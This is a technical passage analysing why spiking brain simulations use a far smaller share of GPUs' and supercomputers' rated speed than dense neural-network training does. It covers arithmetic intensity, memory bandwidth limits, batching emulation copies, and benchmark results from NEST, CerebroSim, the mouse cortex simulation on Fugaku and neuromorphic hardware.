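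NVIDIA rates eight of its B200 GPUs at a combined 36 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for multiplying matrices of 16-bit numbers. That rating assumes that half the entries in one of the matrices are zeros, in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them. For full matrices, the speed is half as high, at 18 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the eight chips, or 2.25 × 10¹⁵ each. NVIDIA lists their combined memory bandwidth as 64 terabytes per second, or 8 terabytes per second each. Dividing each chip's speed on full matrices by its bandwidth gives a break-even of about 281 FLOP per byte.

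Only the chip's matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, can reach these speeds. A spiking simulation does its additions on the ordinary arithmetic units, which are 30 times slower on a B200. The table gives both ratings for the B200 and its successor, Rubin, whose specifications are preliminary.

| Per chip | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit matrix speed, trillion FLOP/s | 2,250 | 4,000 |
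| Ordinary 32-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s | 75 | 130 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 8 | 22 |
| Break-even for 16-bit matrices, FLOP per byte | 281 | 182 |
| Break-even for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, FLOP per byte | 9.4 | 5.9 |

### How matrix multiplication reuses each number

Take two matrices with two rows and two columns each. The first has the rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has the rows (e, f) and (g, h). Their product has four entries:

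ae + bg, af + bh, ce + dg, cf + dh

Each of the eight original numbers appears in two of the entries, so a chip that fetches a number once can use it twice. In matrices with n rows and n columns, it can use each number n times. The product takes n³ multiply-accumulates (a multiplication followed by an addition, counted as two FLOP), or 2n³ FLOP. The chip has to move only the two original matrices and the result, which together contain 3n² numbers. At 2 bytes per number, the arithmetic intensity is 2n³ / (6n²), or n/3. For n = 1,000, that is 333 FLOP per byte, above the break-even of both chips in the table.

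This assumes that each number crosses between memory and chip only once. Large matrices don't fit on the chip, so programs multiply them in blocks and fetch some numbers more than once, but they usually still reuse each fetched number enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

A single large matrix multiplication can run close to a chip's rated speed. *LLMQ* (2025) reports such tests on several NVIDIA chips. An RTX 4090 reached about 103 per cent of its official rating, while an L40S reached only three quarters, even with matrices of 16,384 rows and columns. Manufacturers' ratings can therefore be off by about a quarter, even before accounting for memory limits.

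Training a dense network consists mostly of such multiplications. The program runs many tokens (words or parts of words) through the network together, so it uses each weight it fetches on all of them. Developers usually report model FLOPs utilisation. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines this measure as counting only the FLOP that the model needs for each token. It excludes operations that the program repeats to save memory.

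Whole training runs use a much smaller share of a chip's rated speed than a single matrix multiplication does. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026) reports an average utilisation of 32.9 per cent across runs on 128 to 12,288 GPUs. In *EngGPT2* (2026), utilisation averaged about 21 per cent and peaked at 31 per cent during a 23-day phase of training on up to 512 GPUs. It fell to 14 per cent in a later phase with longer texts, and to 8 per cent in another that required more complicated masking and data processing.

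The share of a chip's rated speed that a dense network uses also depends on the network's size. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes five language models trained on the same four H100 GPUs. The smallest, with 160 million weights, reached 12.4 per cent of rated speed, because fixed overheads took up most of each step. The models with 1.5 and 3.2 billion weights reached about 51 per cent, and the largest, with 6 billion, reached 41.8 per cent.

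The utilisation calculated from a published speed depends on which of the chip's ratings it is divided by. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 1,048 trillion FLOP/s per GPU for training the language model DeepSeek-V3 on NVIDIA's GB200 system. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) derives a 16-bit rating of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s for the same type of GPU. The run used 8-bit numbers, for which NVIDIA rates these chips twice as fast, so its utilisation was 21 per cent. Dividing by the 16-bit rating would give 42 per cent.

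These recent runs mostly used between a fifth and a half of the rated speed. That is less than the "most" in this section's title, but about a thousand times the share that the roofline allows for spike delivery.

### The arithmetic intensity of spike delivery

In Schöfmann and colleagues' simulated version of the cortical microcircuit, each synapse takes up 7 bytes: 4 for the weight, 1 for the delay and 2 for the identity of the target neuron. For each synaptic event, the program reads these 7 bytes and also reads and rewrites a 4-byte ring-buffer slot. It moves 15 bytes for one addition, or about 0.07 FLOP per byte.

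With a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, a B200 could perform at most 530 billion of these additions per second. That is 0.024 per cent of its 16-bit matrix speed and 0.7 per cent of its ordinary 32-bit speed. On Rubin, the limits would be 0.037 and 1.1 per cent.

The 0.7 per cent figure describes how well the program can use the chip's arithmetic units. The 0.024 per cent figure is the relevant one when dividing a brain's operation count by a chip's advertised AI performance. Even with unlimited bandwidth, spike delivery could not reach the full 32-bit rating, because it involves no multiplications and, as Williams and colleagues point out, peak speeds usually assume equal numbers of additions and multiplications.

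Using fewer bits per number helps somewhat. Schöfmann and colleagues found that the microcircuit still passed the benchmark's statistical tests with 16-bit weights. If the ring buffers also used 16 bits, each event would move 9 bytes instead of 15, and the intensity would rise to 0.11 FLOP per byte.

A program can also regenerate synapses whenever it needs them, as Izhikevich's large simulation did, instead of fetching them from memory. This works for networks whose wiring is random by design, but an emulation of a particular brain would have to store that brain's connections.

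Neuron updates make up most of the microcircuit's arithmetic. If nothing is in the cache, each update reads the neuron's voltage, current and ring-buffer slot and writes all three back, which moves 24 bytes. At 5 to 10 FLOP per update, the intensity is 0.2 to 0.4 FLOP per byte, several times that of spike delivery but still far below break-even.

Counting both updates and events, the whole microcircuit performs at least 0.15 FLOP per byte. This could rise to 1.3 if the chip kept all the neurons' variables and ring buffers in its cache and fetched only synapses from main memory. At these ratios, a B200 would reach 0.05 to 0.5 per cent of its 16-bit matrix speed, or 1.6 to 14 per cent of its ordinary 32-bit speed. These figures are calculated from the benchmark's specification, not measured. The higher ratio is conceivable for a network of this size because its ring buffers take up only about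 19 megabytes. A much larger network would have to be spread over many chips to keep the same share of its data in cache.

Simulating the microcircuit as a full matrix would raise the arithmetic intensity without making the simulation faster. The program would perform 2 FLOP per 2-byte weight, or 1 FLOP per byte, which is 15 times the intensity of spike delivery. But it would have to fetch the whole matrix of weights at every step, about 8,000 times as much data as spike delivery moves.

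### Why real programs fall below the ceiling

The 15 bytes are a minimum. Memory delivers data in blocks, typically of 32 bytes on a GPU and 64 on an ordinary processor, and the program has to fetch a whole block even if it needs only 4 bytes of it. If the program stores all the synapses of one sending neuron next to each other, it uses most of the data in each block of synapses it fetches. It uses much less of each block of ring-buffer slots, because the targets of a spike are scattered among the neurons and their delays differ. If the chip fetches a 32-byte block to change one slot and later writes the whole block back, each synaptic event moves 71 bytes instead of 15, and the arithmetic intensity falls to 0.014 FLOP per byte.

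Spreading the network over more processors also breaks up the lists of synapses. If one neuron's 3,880 targets are distributed at random over 5,000 processors, most processors that have any of these targets have only one. Each of those processors fetches a block of 32 or 64 bytes to read only 7 of them. Schöfmann and colleagues give this as the reason that scattered memory access slows spike delivery most in large networks.

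A processor could also perform hundreds of operations in the time a value takes to arrive from main memory. Processors hide this delay by fetching data before the program asks for it, which works when the addresses follow a pattern. Pronold and colleagues describe the order of addresses in spike delivery as practically random. But the program knows which spikes have arrived, so it can request the synapses of later spikes while it handles earlier ones. Pronold and colleagues used such techniques to cut simulation time by up to half, although Cremonesi and colleagues had expected the techniques to be ineffective here.

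Even a program that reads memory in order can lose much of a machine's bandwidth. On a dual-core Opteron, Williams and colleagues measured 15 gigabytes per second with every optimisation in place, but only 2.7 gigabytes per second when reading in order was the only optimisation.

Write conflicts are another problem on chips that run many threads (streams of instructions) in parallel. Suppose a slot contains 2.0 and two threads each try to add 0.5 to it at the same moment. Both read 2.0 and write back 2.5. The correct total is 3.0, so one spike's input is lost. A program can prevent this by making the threads take turns, but that is slow when many spikes reach the same neurons. Schöfmann and colleagues instead give each thread its own block of target neurons, so no two threads write to the same slot. This requires sorting the synapses before the simulation starts.

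Sorting does not speed up the additions themselves. Processors often save time by applying one instruction to several neighbouring numbers. Schöfmann's program updates neurons in pairs this way, but it has to deliver spikes one at a time because each weight goes to a different, unpredictable address.

The threads also get unequal amounts of work. On average, a thread in their simulation processes 2.7 synaptic events per time step. They estimate that the busiest thread processes about 5 to 14 times as many, depending on how the program divides up the network. All the other threads have to wait for it to finish before the next step can begin.

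### Language models can be memory-bound too

A dense network does not always reuse its weights. When a language model writes a reply, it produces one token at a time and needs all of its weights for each one. For a single user, the program multiplies each weight matrix by one column of numbers instead of by another matrix, so it uses each 2-byte weight it fetches for only one multiply-accumulate, which is two FLOPs. The arithmetic intensity is about 1 FLOP per byte, which limits a B200 to 0.36 per cent of its rated matrix speed. That limit is 15 times the ceiling for spike delivery, but still much closer to that ceiling than to the utilisation of a training run.

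Measurements support this. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, each serving one user, on four types of GPU. An L4 used about 81 per cent of its memory bandwidth of 300 gigabytes per second, while an H100 used only 27 per cent of its 3,350 gigabytes per second. At 1 FLOP per byte, the H100 was therefore doing useful arithmetic at about 0.09 per cent of its rated speed.

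Companies that serve language models get around this by processing many users' requests together. *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025) explains that the chip then loads the weights once and reuses them for every request in the batch. With 32 requests, each weight is used in 32 multiply-accumulates, and the intensity of those multiplications rises to about 32 FLOP per byte. Reading a prompt is efficient even for one user, because the program has all the tokens from the start and can process them together.

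Judging by its ratings, an H100 needs a batch of about 300 requests to reach break-even. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) finds that dense models stop being memory-bound much earlier, at 25 to 49 requests. The chip is still far from its rated speed then, partly because its matrix units process at least 64 rows at a time, and a batch of 32 requests fills only half of those rows.

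Batching does not help with attention, the step in which the model reads stored data about the text so far in order to write the next token. Each request has its own text, so the chip must fetch this data separately for each one. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) found that with large batches, attention used up the memory bandwidth, and the arithmetic units ran at below 20 per cent for most of the time it took to produce a token. *SLIM* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the 7-billion-weight model Mistral-7B with 256 requests, where memory was close to its limit and the matrix units were well below theirs.

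A chip can get closer to its rated speed when the texts are short. *LIMINAL* (2025) models the performance of hypothetical chips and finds that their matrix units run at 1 per cent of their rated speed or less when there are few requests. When there are many requests and the texts are short, arithmetic limits DeepSeek-V3's speed on all three of the designs that use conventional main memory.

Many recent language models are also not fully dense. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, or experts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one with 501 billion weights, of which each token uses 23 billion, or about 5 per cent. The batch must therefore be roughly 20 times as large for each fetched weight to be used as often as in a dense model.

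High utilisation therefore depends on having enough work that needs the same weights at the same time. A spiking simulation of a single brain can't process many time steps together, the way a language model processes the tokens of a prompt, because the spikes in each step depend on earlier ones. But someone running thousands of copies of the same emulation might try to batch them.

### Could copies of an emulation share their synapses?

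Suppose one machine runs B copies of the microcircuit in step. The copies have identical synapses but receive different inputs, so different neurons spike in each. When a neuron spikes in several copies during the same time step, the program can fetch that neuron's list of synapses once and use it for all of them. The estimate below is calculated from the benchmark's firing rate, not from measurements of such a program.

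Let p be the probability that a given neuron spikes in one copy during one step. On average, the neuron spikes in Bp copies per step. The program needs its synapse list only if the neuron spikes in at least one copy, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^B when the copies are independent. The average number of uses per fetched list is therefore

Bp / (1 − (1 − p)^B)

In a dense network serving B requests, every request uses every weight, so p = 1 and the formula gives B uses per fetch. In the microcircuit, about one neuron in 3,125 spikes in each step, so p is about 0.00032.

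Sharing also reduces only part of the traffic. The 7 bytes of synapse data are the same in every copy, but each copy has its own ring buffers, which still require 8 bytes per event. The last column of the table accounts for this.

| Copies | Uses per fetched synapse list | FLOP per byte in spike delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 0.067 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.071 |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.099 |
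| 100,000 | 32 | 0.122 |

Running a thousand copies of a spiking simulation together gains almost nothing, because a given neuron usually spikes in none of them during a given step. Even with unlimited copies, spike delivery cannot exceed 0.125 FLOP per byte, less than twice the figure for one copy. With a thousand requests, by contrast, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 5 per cent of its weights for each token would use each fetched weight about 50 times.

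Keeping the ring buffers in the chip's cache would remove that limit, but the buffers for 10,000 copies of the microcircuit would not fit. At about 19 megabytes per copy, they would take up 185 gigabytes, which is more than even the 180 gigabytes of main memory on a B200.

Some networks would allow more sharing. The test network that Pronold and colleagues used has longer delays, so a program could collect 15 steps of spikes before delivering them. At the microcircuit's firing rate, 1,000 copies would then use each fetched list about 4.8 times instead of 1.2. Sharing would also increase if the copies tended to fire together, or if a few very active neurons produced most of the spikes. None of this would change the limit set by the ring buffers.

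The calculation also assumes that the synapses never change. The same language model can serve millions of users because its weights stay fixed during use. An emulation that forms memories would have to change its synapses as it runs, so copies with different experiences would soon have different weights. They could still share the targets and delays, which make up 3 of the 7 bytes, unless learning also created or removed synapses. Sharing only those 3 bytes across unlimited copies would raise the intensity of spike delivery from 0.067 to 0.083 FLOP per byte.

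## What share of rated speed have brain simulations reached?

The largest brain simulations with published FLOP/s figures ran at 1 to 1.5 per cent of their computers' rated 64-bit speed, whereas recent training runs of dense networks mostly reached a fifth to a half. Researchers who studied smaller simulations phase by phase found that memory slowed the processors in all of them. The phase it slowed most depended on the type of neuron and synapse.

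### Spike delivery in NEST

Pronold and colleagues measured how long the NEST simulator spends in each phase of its cycle as a network grows. They gave each process (a running copy of the program with its own part of the network) 125,000 neurons and 12 threads, and increased the number of processes from 2 to 1,024, so the largest network had 128 million neurons. In this kind of test, called weak scaling, the run would ideally take equally long at every size because the number of neurons per process stays the same.

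The time for neuron updates stayed constant, but spike delivery took 4.5 times as long with 1,024 processes as with 2 and was the slowest phase throughout. In the microcircuit, neuron updates account for at least 80 per cent of the arithmetic. If the proportions are even roughly similar in NEST's test network, spike delivery takes most of the time while doing little of the arithmetic.

The original program read one synapse at a time, located the target's ring buffer, and waited for that buffer to arrive from memory. Pronold and colleagues rewrote the delivery phase to work in batches of 16. For each batch of spikes, the new program looks up where the 16 lists of synapses begin, then how long each list is, and then starts delivering. During delivery, it collects 16 synapses, requests all 16 ring buffers at once, and adds the weights when the buffers have arrived. The requests don't depend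 on one another, so the waiting times overlap.

Together with an earlier reorganisation that let the threads sort incoming spikes in parallel, this cut spike delivery time by a factor of 2.1 with 2 processes and 2.9 with 1,024. Total simulation time fell by 43 per cent in the smallest runs, 49 per cent with 512 processes and 28 per cent with 1,024, where communication had become the slowest phase. The network's arithmetic was the same before and after, so utilisation rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.

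These gains come from a machine with Intel's older Haswell processors. On newer Skylake processors, requesting the ring buffers in advance made no difference or slowed down small runs, perhaps because the newer chips already fetch the data in time automatically. Batching the lists still cut run time, excluding communication, by up to 20 per cent, but the Skylake machine was too small for tests with more than 90 processes.

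The test network's delays are also unusually convenient, because they don't require it to exchange spikes at every step. Pronold and colleagues expect communication to take up more of the run time in models that must do so, like the microcircuit, so faster delivery would help them less.

### Why more detailed neurons do not use the chip much better

One might expect detailed neurons to come closer to a chip's rated speed, since they need so much more arithmetic. Cremonesi and Schürmann (2020), in *Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models*, predicted how long each phase of a simulation would take on an 18-core Skylake processor and checked the predictions against benchmarks. They compared three published networks:

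- integrate-and-fire point neurons with current-based synapses, where each spike adds a fixed amount of current, as in the microcircuit;
- point neurons with conductance-based synapses, where a spike changes how easily current flows through the membrane, so that the resulting current also depends on the neuron's voltage;
- fully branched neurons with conductance-based synapses.

The first four rows of the table below are for one neuron during one simulated second, with spikes arriving at one per second. The last two rows are the predicted simulation speeds multiplied by the FLOP in the first row and divided by the chip's rated speed. That rating, 1,325 billion 64-bit FLOP/s, comes from *Analytic Performance Modeling and Analysis of Detailed Neuron Simulations* (Cremonesi, Hager and colleagues, 2019), which used the same processor.

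| | Point neurons, current-based | Point neurons, conductance-based | Branched neurons, conductance-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 2.3 × 10⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 8.5 × 10⁹ |
| Data moved | 1 megabyte | 130 megabytes | 31 gigabytes |
| FLOP per byte | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Memory needed to store the neuron | 270 kilobytes | 10 kilobytes | 2,900 kilobytes |
| Share of rated speed, all data fetched at every step | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
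| Share of rated speed, several steps per fetch where possible | 0.9% | 1.0% | 2.5% |

A branched neuron takes 37,000 times as many FLOP as the simplest point neuron, but it also moves 31,000 times as much data, so its arithmetic intensity is almost the same. Cremonesi and Schürmann suggest this is because all three models use similar equations and a detailed neuron has more of them. The chip can move 105 gigabytes per second, which gives it a break-even intensity of about 13 FLOP per byte. All three networks are far below that, and each uses over 90 per cent of the memory bandwidth well before all 18 cores are busy.

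The percentages are rough. If we divide the 105 gigabytes per second by the data volumes in the table, the first network could reach 1.8 per cent of rated speed and the third 2.1 per cent, rather than 0.3 and 1.1. Even so, none of the three gets much beyond 2 per cent if the program has to fetch everything at every step.

A program can sometimes avoid that by advancing one neuron through all the steps up to the next exchange of spikes, while that neuron's data are still in the cache, before moving on to the next neuron. This helps the first and third networks but not the second, whose shortest delay is a single time step.

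The first network is predicted to run another 34 times faster, at about 31 per cent of the rated speed, if all its data stay in the fastest cache. Cremonesi and Schürmann warn that this figure may be highly optimistic, and even one of these neurons, with its synapses, is too large for one core's fastest cache. But the prediction still shows that the arithmetic itself is not what keeps utilisation near 1 per cent.

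### Why the type of synapse matters more than anatomy

The two conductance-based networks both saturate the memory bandwidth with only a few cores, even though one has point neurons and the other has neurons with full anatomical detail. The current-based network needs somewhat more cores.

In the current-based network, spike delivery takes most of the time. Each core spends much of that time waiting for scattered data, so it takes more cores to saturate the memory bandwidth. In the conductance-based networks, the current through a synapse depends on the neuron's voltage, which changes at every step, so the program must keep recalculating what each synapse and ion channel contributes to the neuron's equations. It reads long arrays in order and does little arithmetic on each entry, which saturates the bandwidth with fewer cores.

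Anatomical detail mostly determines how many of these entries there are. This detail makes the simulation roughly 500 times slower but hardly changes what limits its speed.

Cremonesi and colleagues studied the branched neurons more closely, using CoreNEURON, a fast version of the widely used simulator NEURON. About 80 per cent of the run time went into calculating the currents through ion channels and synapses and updating the state of each channel and synapse. Calculating the currents needs a lot of memory bandwidth. For one type of ion channel, the code performs six additions, subtractions and multiplications and moves 136 bytes, or 0.04 FLOP per byte. The state updates suit the processor better because they involve exponentials and divisions, which take many cycles for each number fetched.

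Spike delivery rarely exceeded 10 per cent of the run time. A single delivery is slow because these synapses weaken and strengthen with use. When spikes arrive in random order, each delivery moves about 1,740 bytes and takes a core 740 clock cycles, six times as long as when the synapses are next to each other in memory. But deliveries happen only when there are spikes, while the current and state phases process every channel and synapse at every step. Cremonesi and colleagues caution that these proportions depend on their benchmark and may not hold for all models of this type.

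They also ran the same simulation on two Intel processors introduced about five years apart. The newer one has 7.5 times the rated speed but only 2.6 times the memory bandwidth, and it ran the simulation about 3 times faster. A prediction based on rated speed would have been too high by a factor of 2.5, while one based on bandwidth would have been nearly right.

### A mouse cortex and two human-sized networks

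The largest simulation of detailed neurons with a published speed is a model of the whole mouse cortex, which Kuriyama and colleagues (2025) ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. According to Feng and colleagues, who built CerebroSim, the mouse model had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses and ran on 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes (separate computers). They give its estimated speed as 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Each node is rated at about 3.38 trillion 64-bit FLOP/s, or 492 × 10¹⁵ for all the nodes in the run, so the simulation reached about 1.5 per cent of the rated speed.

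CerebroSim simulated a much larger network of much simpler neurons. It ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Each node has a rated 64-bit speed of 1.206 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, for a total of 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Feng and colleagues report a sustained speed of 2.444 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is 1.1 per cent of the rated total.

For each second of computing, the mouse simulation performed nearly 3,000 times as many FLOP per neuron as CerebroSim. The two still reached similar shares of rated speed, as one would expect from Cremonesi and Schürmann's finding that arithmetic intensity hardly depends on the level of detail.

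Little of CerebroSim's low utilisation comes from the delays created by spreading a network over thousands of nodes. On 144 nodes, with a proportionally smaller network, the program ran at 0.21 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 1.2 per cent of rated speed. Speed per node fell by only about a tenth when the program went from 144 nodes to 18,432. Most of the shortfall must therefore arise within the nodes. Feng and colleagues describe spike delivery there as primarily memory-bound.

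Communication could easily have been a much bigger problem. Each LineShine node ran 16 processes, and an average process had to send spikes to about 19,000 others, in messages averaging 357 bytes. Links between nodes usually approach their full bandwidth only with packets of 4 to 8 kilobytes. If sent separately, messages of 357 bytes would use about 4.4 per cent of the bandwidth a link can reach with 8-kilobyte packets.

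CerebroSim deals with this by passing spikes along fixed routes through other processes, each of which bundles the spikes that have the same next stop. The program also uses the brain's signal delays. Spikes in this network take an average of 76 time steps to arrive, so most messages can travel before they are needed, while the processors are busy with other work. In the tests, this made the simulation 59 to 262 per cent faster than standard methods that send every spike to every process.

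Hiding communication behind computation works only while each node has enough computing to do. When Feng and colleagues ran the whole network on 18,432 nodes instead of 4,608, it ran 3.8 times faster, close to the ideal factor of 4. With a network half the size, the processors finished computing too soon to hide the communication, and efficiency on 18,432 nodes fell to 71 per cent. Cremonesi and Schürmann had predicted that delays in the links between nodes would come to dominate very large simulations, but they modelled programs in which every process receives all the spikes. CerebroSim's results suggest that, with a better method of communication, simulations can grow much larger before these delays dominate.

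Feng and colleagues report that the computing took 2,867 to 2,930 seconds, depending on the number of nodes, but they do not say how much brain activity they simulated in that time or how they counted FLOP. The real-time factor (computing time divided by simulated time) therefore cannot be calculated from the paper, even with the 24.44 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the 1.1 per cent.

The other human-sized simulation is the Digital Brain, by Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai (2024). It had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, about half as many as CerebroSim, and ran on 14,012 GPUs. Feng and colleagues give no FLOP/s figure for it, but we can calculate a rough upper limit. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds and the simplest neurons, a network of this size needs about 4 to 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per simulated second. If it had run in real time, each GPU would have performed 0.3 to 0.6 trillion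 FLOP per second, at most 0.6 per cent of the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s that Carlsmith gives for a V100. A slower run would have used less. In a 2023 preprint, *Digital Twin Brain*, Lu and colleagues concluded from their scaling tests that communication and memory access, rather than arithmetic, limit the simulation.

### Are brain simulations unusual?

Two standard supercomputer benchmarks help put these percentages in context. The first, HPL (High Performance Linpack), solves a large system of linear equations in which every unknown can appear in every equation. Most of the computation is multiplying full matrices, as in a dense neural network. HPL results determine the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers.

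The second, HPCG (High Performance Conjugate Gradients), also solves linear equations, but each unknown depends only on its immediate neighbours in a three-dimensional grid. Nearly all the coefficients are zero, and the program stores only the nonzero ones. For each of these, a typical version fetches the 8-byte coefficient and its 4-byte position, then performs one multiply-accumulate. That is about 0.17 FLOP per byte, in the same range as Cremonesi and Schürmann's three networks. Its designers wanted it to resemble common scientific programs, such as simulations of heat flow or of stress in materials, more closely than HPL does.

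According to the TOP500 list of November 2020, Fugaku reached 442 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on HPL, out of a rated 537 × 10¹⁵. On HPCG, it reached 16 × 10¹⁵. The last column of the table divides each program's achieved speed by the peak bandwidth of the machine's fastest main memory, which is about 1 terabyte per second for each Fugaku node and 8 for each LineShine node.

| Program | Machine | Achieved, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Rated, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Share of rated speed | FLOP per byte of available bandwidth |
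|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPL | Fugaku | 442 | 537 | 82% | 2.7 |
| HPCG | Fugaku | 16 | 537 | 3.0% | 0.10 |
| Mouse cortex | Fugaku | 7.3 (estimated) | 492 | 1.5% | 0.05 |
| CerebroSim | LineShine | 24.4 | 2,223 | 1.1% | 0.17 |

The mouse cortex simulation reached half the share of Fugaku's rated speed that HPCG did. Brain simulations therefore look fairly typical of programs that work with sparse data, though somewhat slow. HPL and the dense networks that resemble it are the outliers.

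CerebroSim has the lowest share of rated speed in the table, but it did more arithmetic per byte of available bandwidth than HPCG did on Fugaku. Relative to its rated speed, LineShine has less than a quarter of Fugaku's memory bandwidth, so a memory-bound program will reach a lower share of rated speed there even if it is just as well written. The ratio of bandwidth to rated speed also explains why CerebroSim's 1.1 per cent is so much higher than the ceilings calculated earlier for a B200. The B200's matrix units need 281 FLOP per byte to reach their rated speed, while a LineShine node needs about 15. At the microcircuit's minimum of 0.15 FLOP per byte, the roofline would limit a LineShine node to 1.0 per cent of its rated speed, which is close to CerebroSim's figure. The match may be a coincidence, since it depends on how Feng and colleagues counted their FLOP.

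### What utilisation can and cannot show

If two runs perform the same operations on the same machine, the one with twice the utilisation finishes in half the time. Utilisation therefore works well for comparing versions of one program, such as NEST before and after the changes to spike delivery, or for measuring how much speed per node CerebroSim loses as it grows.

Utilisation is a poor way to compare programs that do different amounts of arithmetic for the same result. For example, one program might simulate the microcircuit with about 7 × 10⁹ FLOP per simulated second and run at 1 per cent of a chip's rated speed. Another might update all 300 million synapses at every step, at one FLOP each, for a total of 3 × 10¹² FLOP per simulated second. It reads the synapses in order, which suits the memory better, so it might reach 3 per cent. The second program would have three times the utilisation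 of the first but take about 140 times as long.

Any improvement that skips unnecessary arithmetic can lower utilisation, and extra arithmetic can raise it. On the Graphcore chips that Schöfmann and colleagues used, adding up the 16 copies of the ring buffers takes more FLOP than the model itself. A developer who counts these additions would report at least twice the FLOP/s of one who leaves them out, for the same run.

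In principle, one can avoid the problem by counting only useful FLOP, as developers of language models do when they exclude repeated operations. This is fairly straightforward for a dense network because the size of its matrices determines the number of multiplications. Spiking simulations have no agreed count of useful FLOP. Hardware counters include every FLOP the processor performs, useful or not. A count based on the equations depends on how many FLOP one assigns to an exponential, whether random background input belongs to the model, and whether one counts operations for synapses that receive no spike. CerebroSim can also regenerate its synapses instead of storing them, which adds arithmetic that other programs don't need.

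These choices matter when someone uses a utilisation figure to estimate the rated speed a simulation needs from its operation count. A human-sized network takes 4 to 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per simulated second. Dividing that by a utilisation of 1.1 per cent suggests that a computer like LineShine would need a rated speed of 0.4 to 0.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to run the network in real time. The nodes that ran CerebroSim are rated at 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so by this reasoning the simulated brain should have run about three to six times faster than a living one.

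Feng and colleagues make no such claim, and they would probably have mentioned it if it were true. A likelier explanation is that their 24.44 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s includes much more arithmetic than the minimum for neurons and synapses. For example, their model gives every neuron random background input, and drawing random numbers at every step could easily take more operations than the update itself. If the program performs ten times the minimum arithmetic, its utilisation counting only the minimum FLOP is 0.11 per cent, and the same division gives a machine ten times as large.

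## How much does better-suited hardware help?

The fastest published run of the cortical microcircuit benchmark uses four chips that keep all their data in memory beside the processor cores. It is about 6 times faster than the best run on a single GPU and 12 times faster than the best run on ordinary processors. These gains are much smaller than the roughly thousandfold gap between the utilisation of a dense network in training and the ceiling on utilisation for spike delivery.

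### One network on six machines

The microcircuit's neurons, synapses and time steps stay the same from one machine to the next, so it allows a fairly controlled comparison. Schöfmann and colleagues list the best published results for several types of hardware:

- SpiNNaker 1, a computer made of many small processors and designed for spiking networks
- two servers with ordinary AMD processors
- a GPU
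- neuroAIx, a cluster of 35 FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays), which are chips whose circuits a designer can rewire for a particular task
- a single newer FPGA, the Agilex 7, which Lindqvist and Podobas (2024), in *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs*, programmed in several different ways
- their own four Graphcore IPUs.

The table gives energy in nanojoules (billionths of a joule). The GPU and IPU speed ratings come from the manufacturers. The ratings for the AMD processors and the Agilex are calculated from the number of arithmetic units and the clock rate. The last column is the model's minimum arithmetic, 5 to 9 × 10⁹ FLOP per simulated second, divided by the product of the rated speed and the real-time factor.

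| Machine | Real-time factor | Energy per synaptic event, nJ | Rated 32-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s | Share of rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker 1, 12 boards | 1.00 | 601 | none | – |
| Two servers, four AMD processors | 0.53 | 480 | 16 | 0.06 to 0.11% |
| One NVIDIA RTX 4090 GPU | 0.27 | 74 | 83 | 0.02 to 0.04% |
| neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 0.05 | 48 | none | – |
| One Agilex 7 FPGA | 0.79 | 21 | 5 | 0.12 to 0.21% |
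| Four Graphcore IPUs | 0.044 | 13 | 350 | 0.03 to 0.06% |

SpiNNaker 1 and neuroAIx have no rating because neither SpiNNaker's cores nor the arithmetic blocks on neuroAIx's older FPGAs handle floating-point numbers directly.

Better-suited hardware speeds up the simulation but does not bring it much closer to the machine's rated speed. None of the four rated machines uses much more than 0.2 per cent of its rated speed on the model's own arithmetic. The IPUs run the simulation fastest, but they use less than 0.1 per cent of their rated 32-bit speed and about 0.01 per cent of their 16-bit matrix rating of 1,400 trillion FLOP/s.

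Rated speed is also a poor guide to which machine will be faster. The GPU is rated five times as fast as the AMD servers but runs the simulation only twice as fast. The Agilex simulates about five times as much brain time per rated FLOP/s as the GPU.

The programs differ as well as the machines. In 2018, SpiNNaker 1 took 20 seconds to simulate one second of the microcircuit. A year later, another group ran the same model in real time on the same type of chip by changing how the processors shared the work on synapses. They used about 1.5 times as many chips, so most of the twentyfold speedup came from the software. The GPU and Agilex programs also draw random spikes for each neuron as background input, whereas the other four use a constant current, which takes less computation.

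Transistor size also matters. Schöfmann and colleagues cite a comparison of CPU, GPU and SpiNNaker results in which the real-time factor falls roughly with the square of the chips' process size, a nominal measure of transistor size. SpiNNaker 1 used 130-nanometre chips, so much of the improvement since then may come from smaller transistors. FPGAs are an exception to this trend. neuroAIx runs five times as fast as the RTX 4090, a 5-nanometre chip, using 28-nanometre FPGAs, although it needs 35 of them.

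### What the energy figures include

Schöfmann and colleagues warn that the energy figures cover different parts of each machine. Their 13 nanojoules include only the power the IPUs drew, while the 48 nanojoules for neuroAIx include external memory and everything else on the boards. The IPUs appear 3.6 times as efficient, but part of that advantage comes from the difference in what each group measured.

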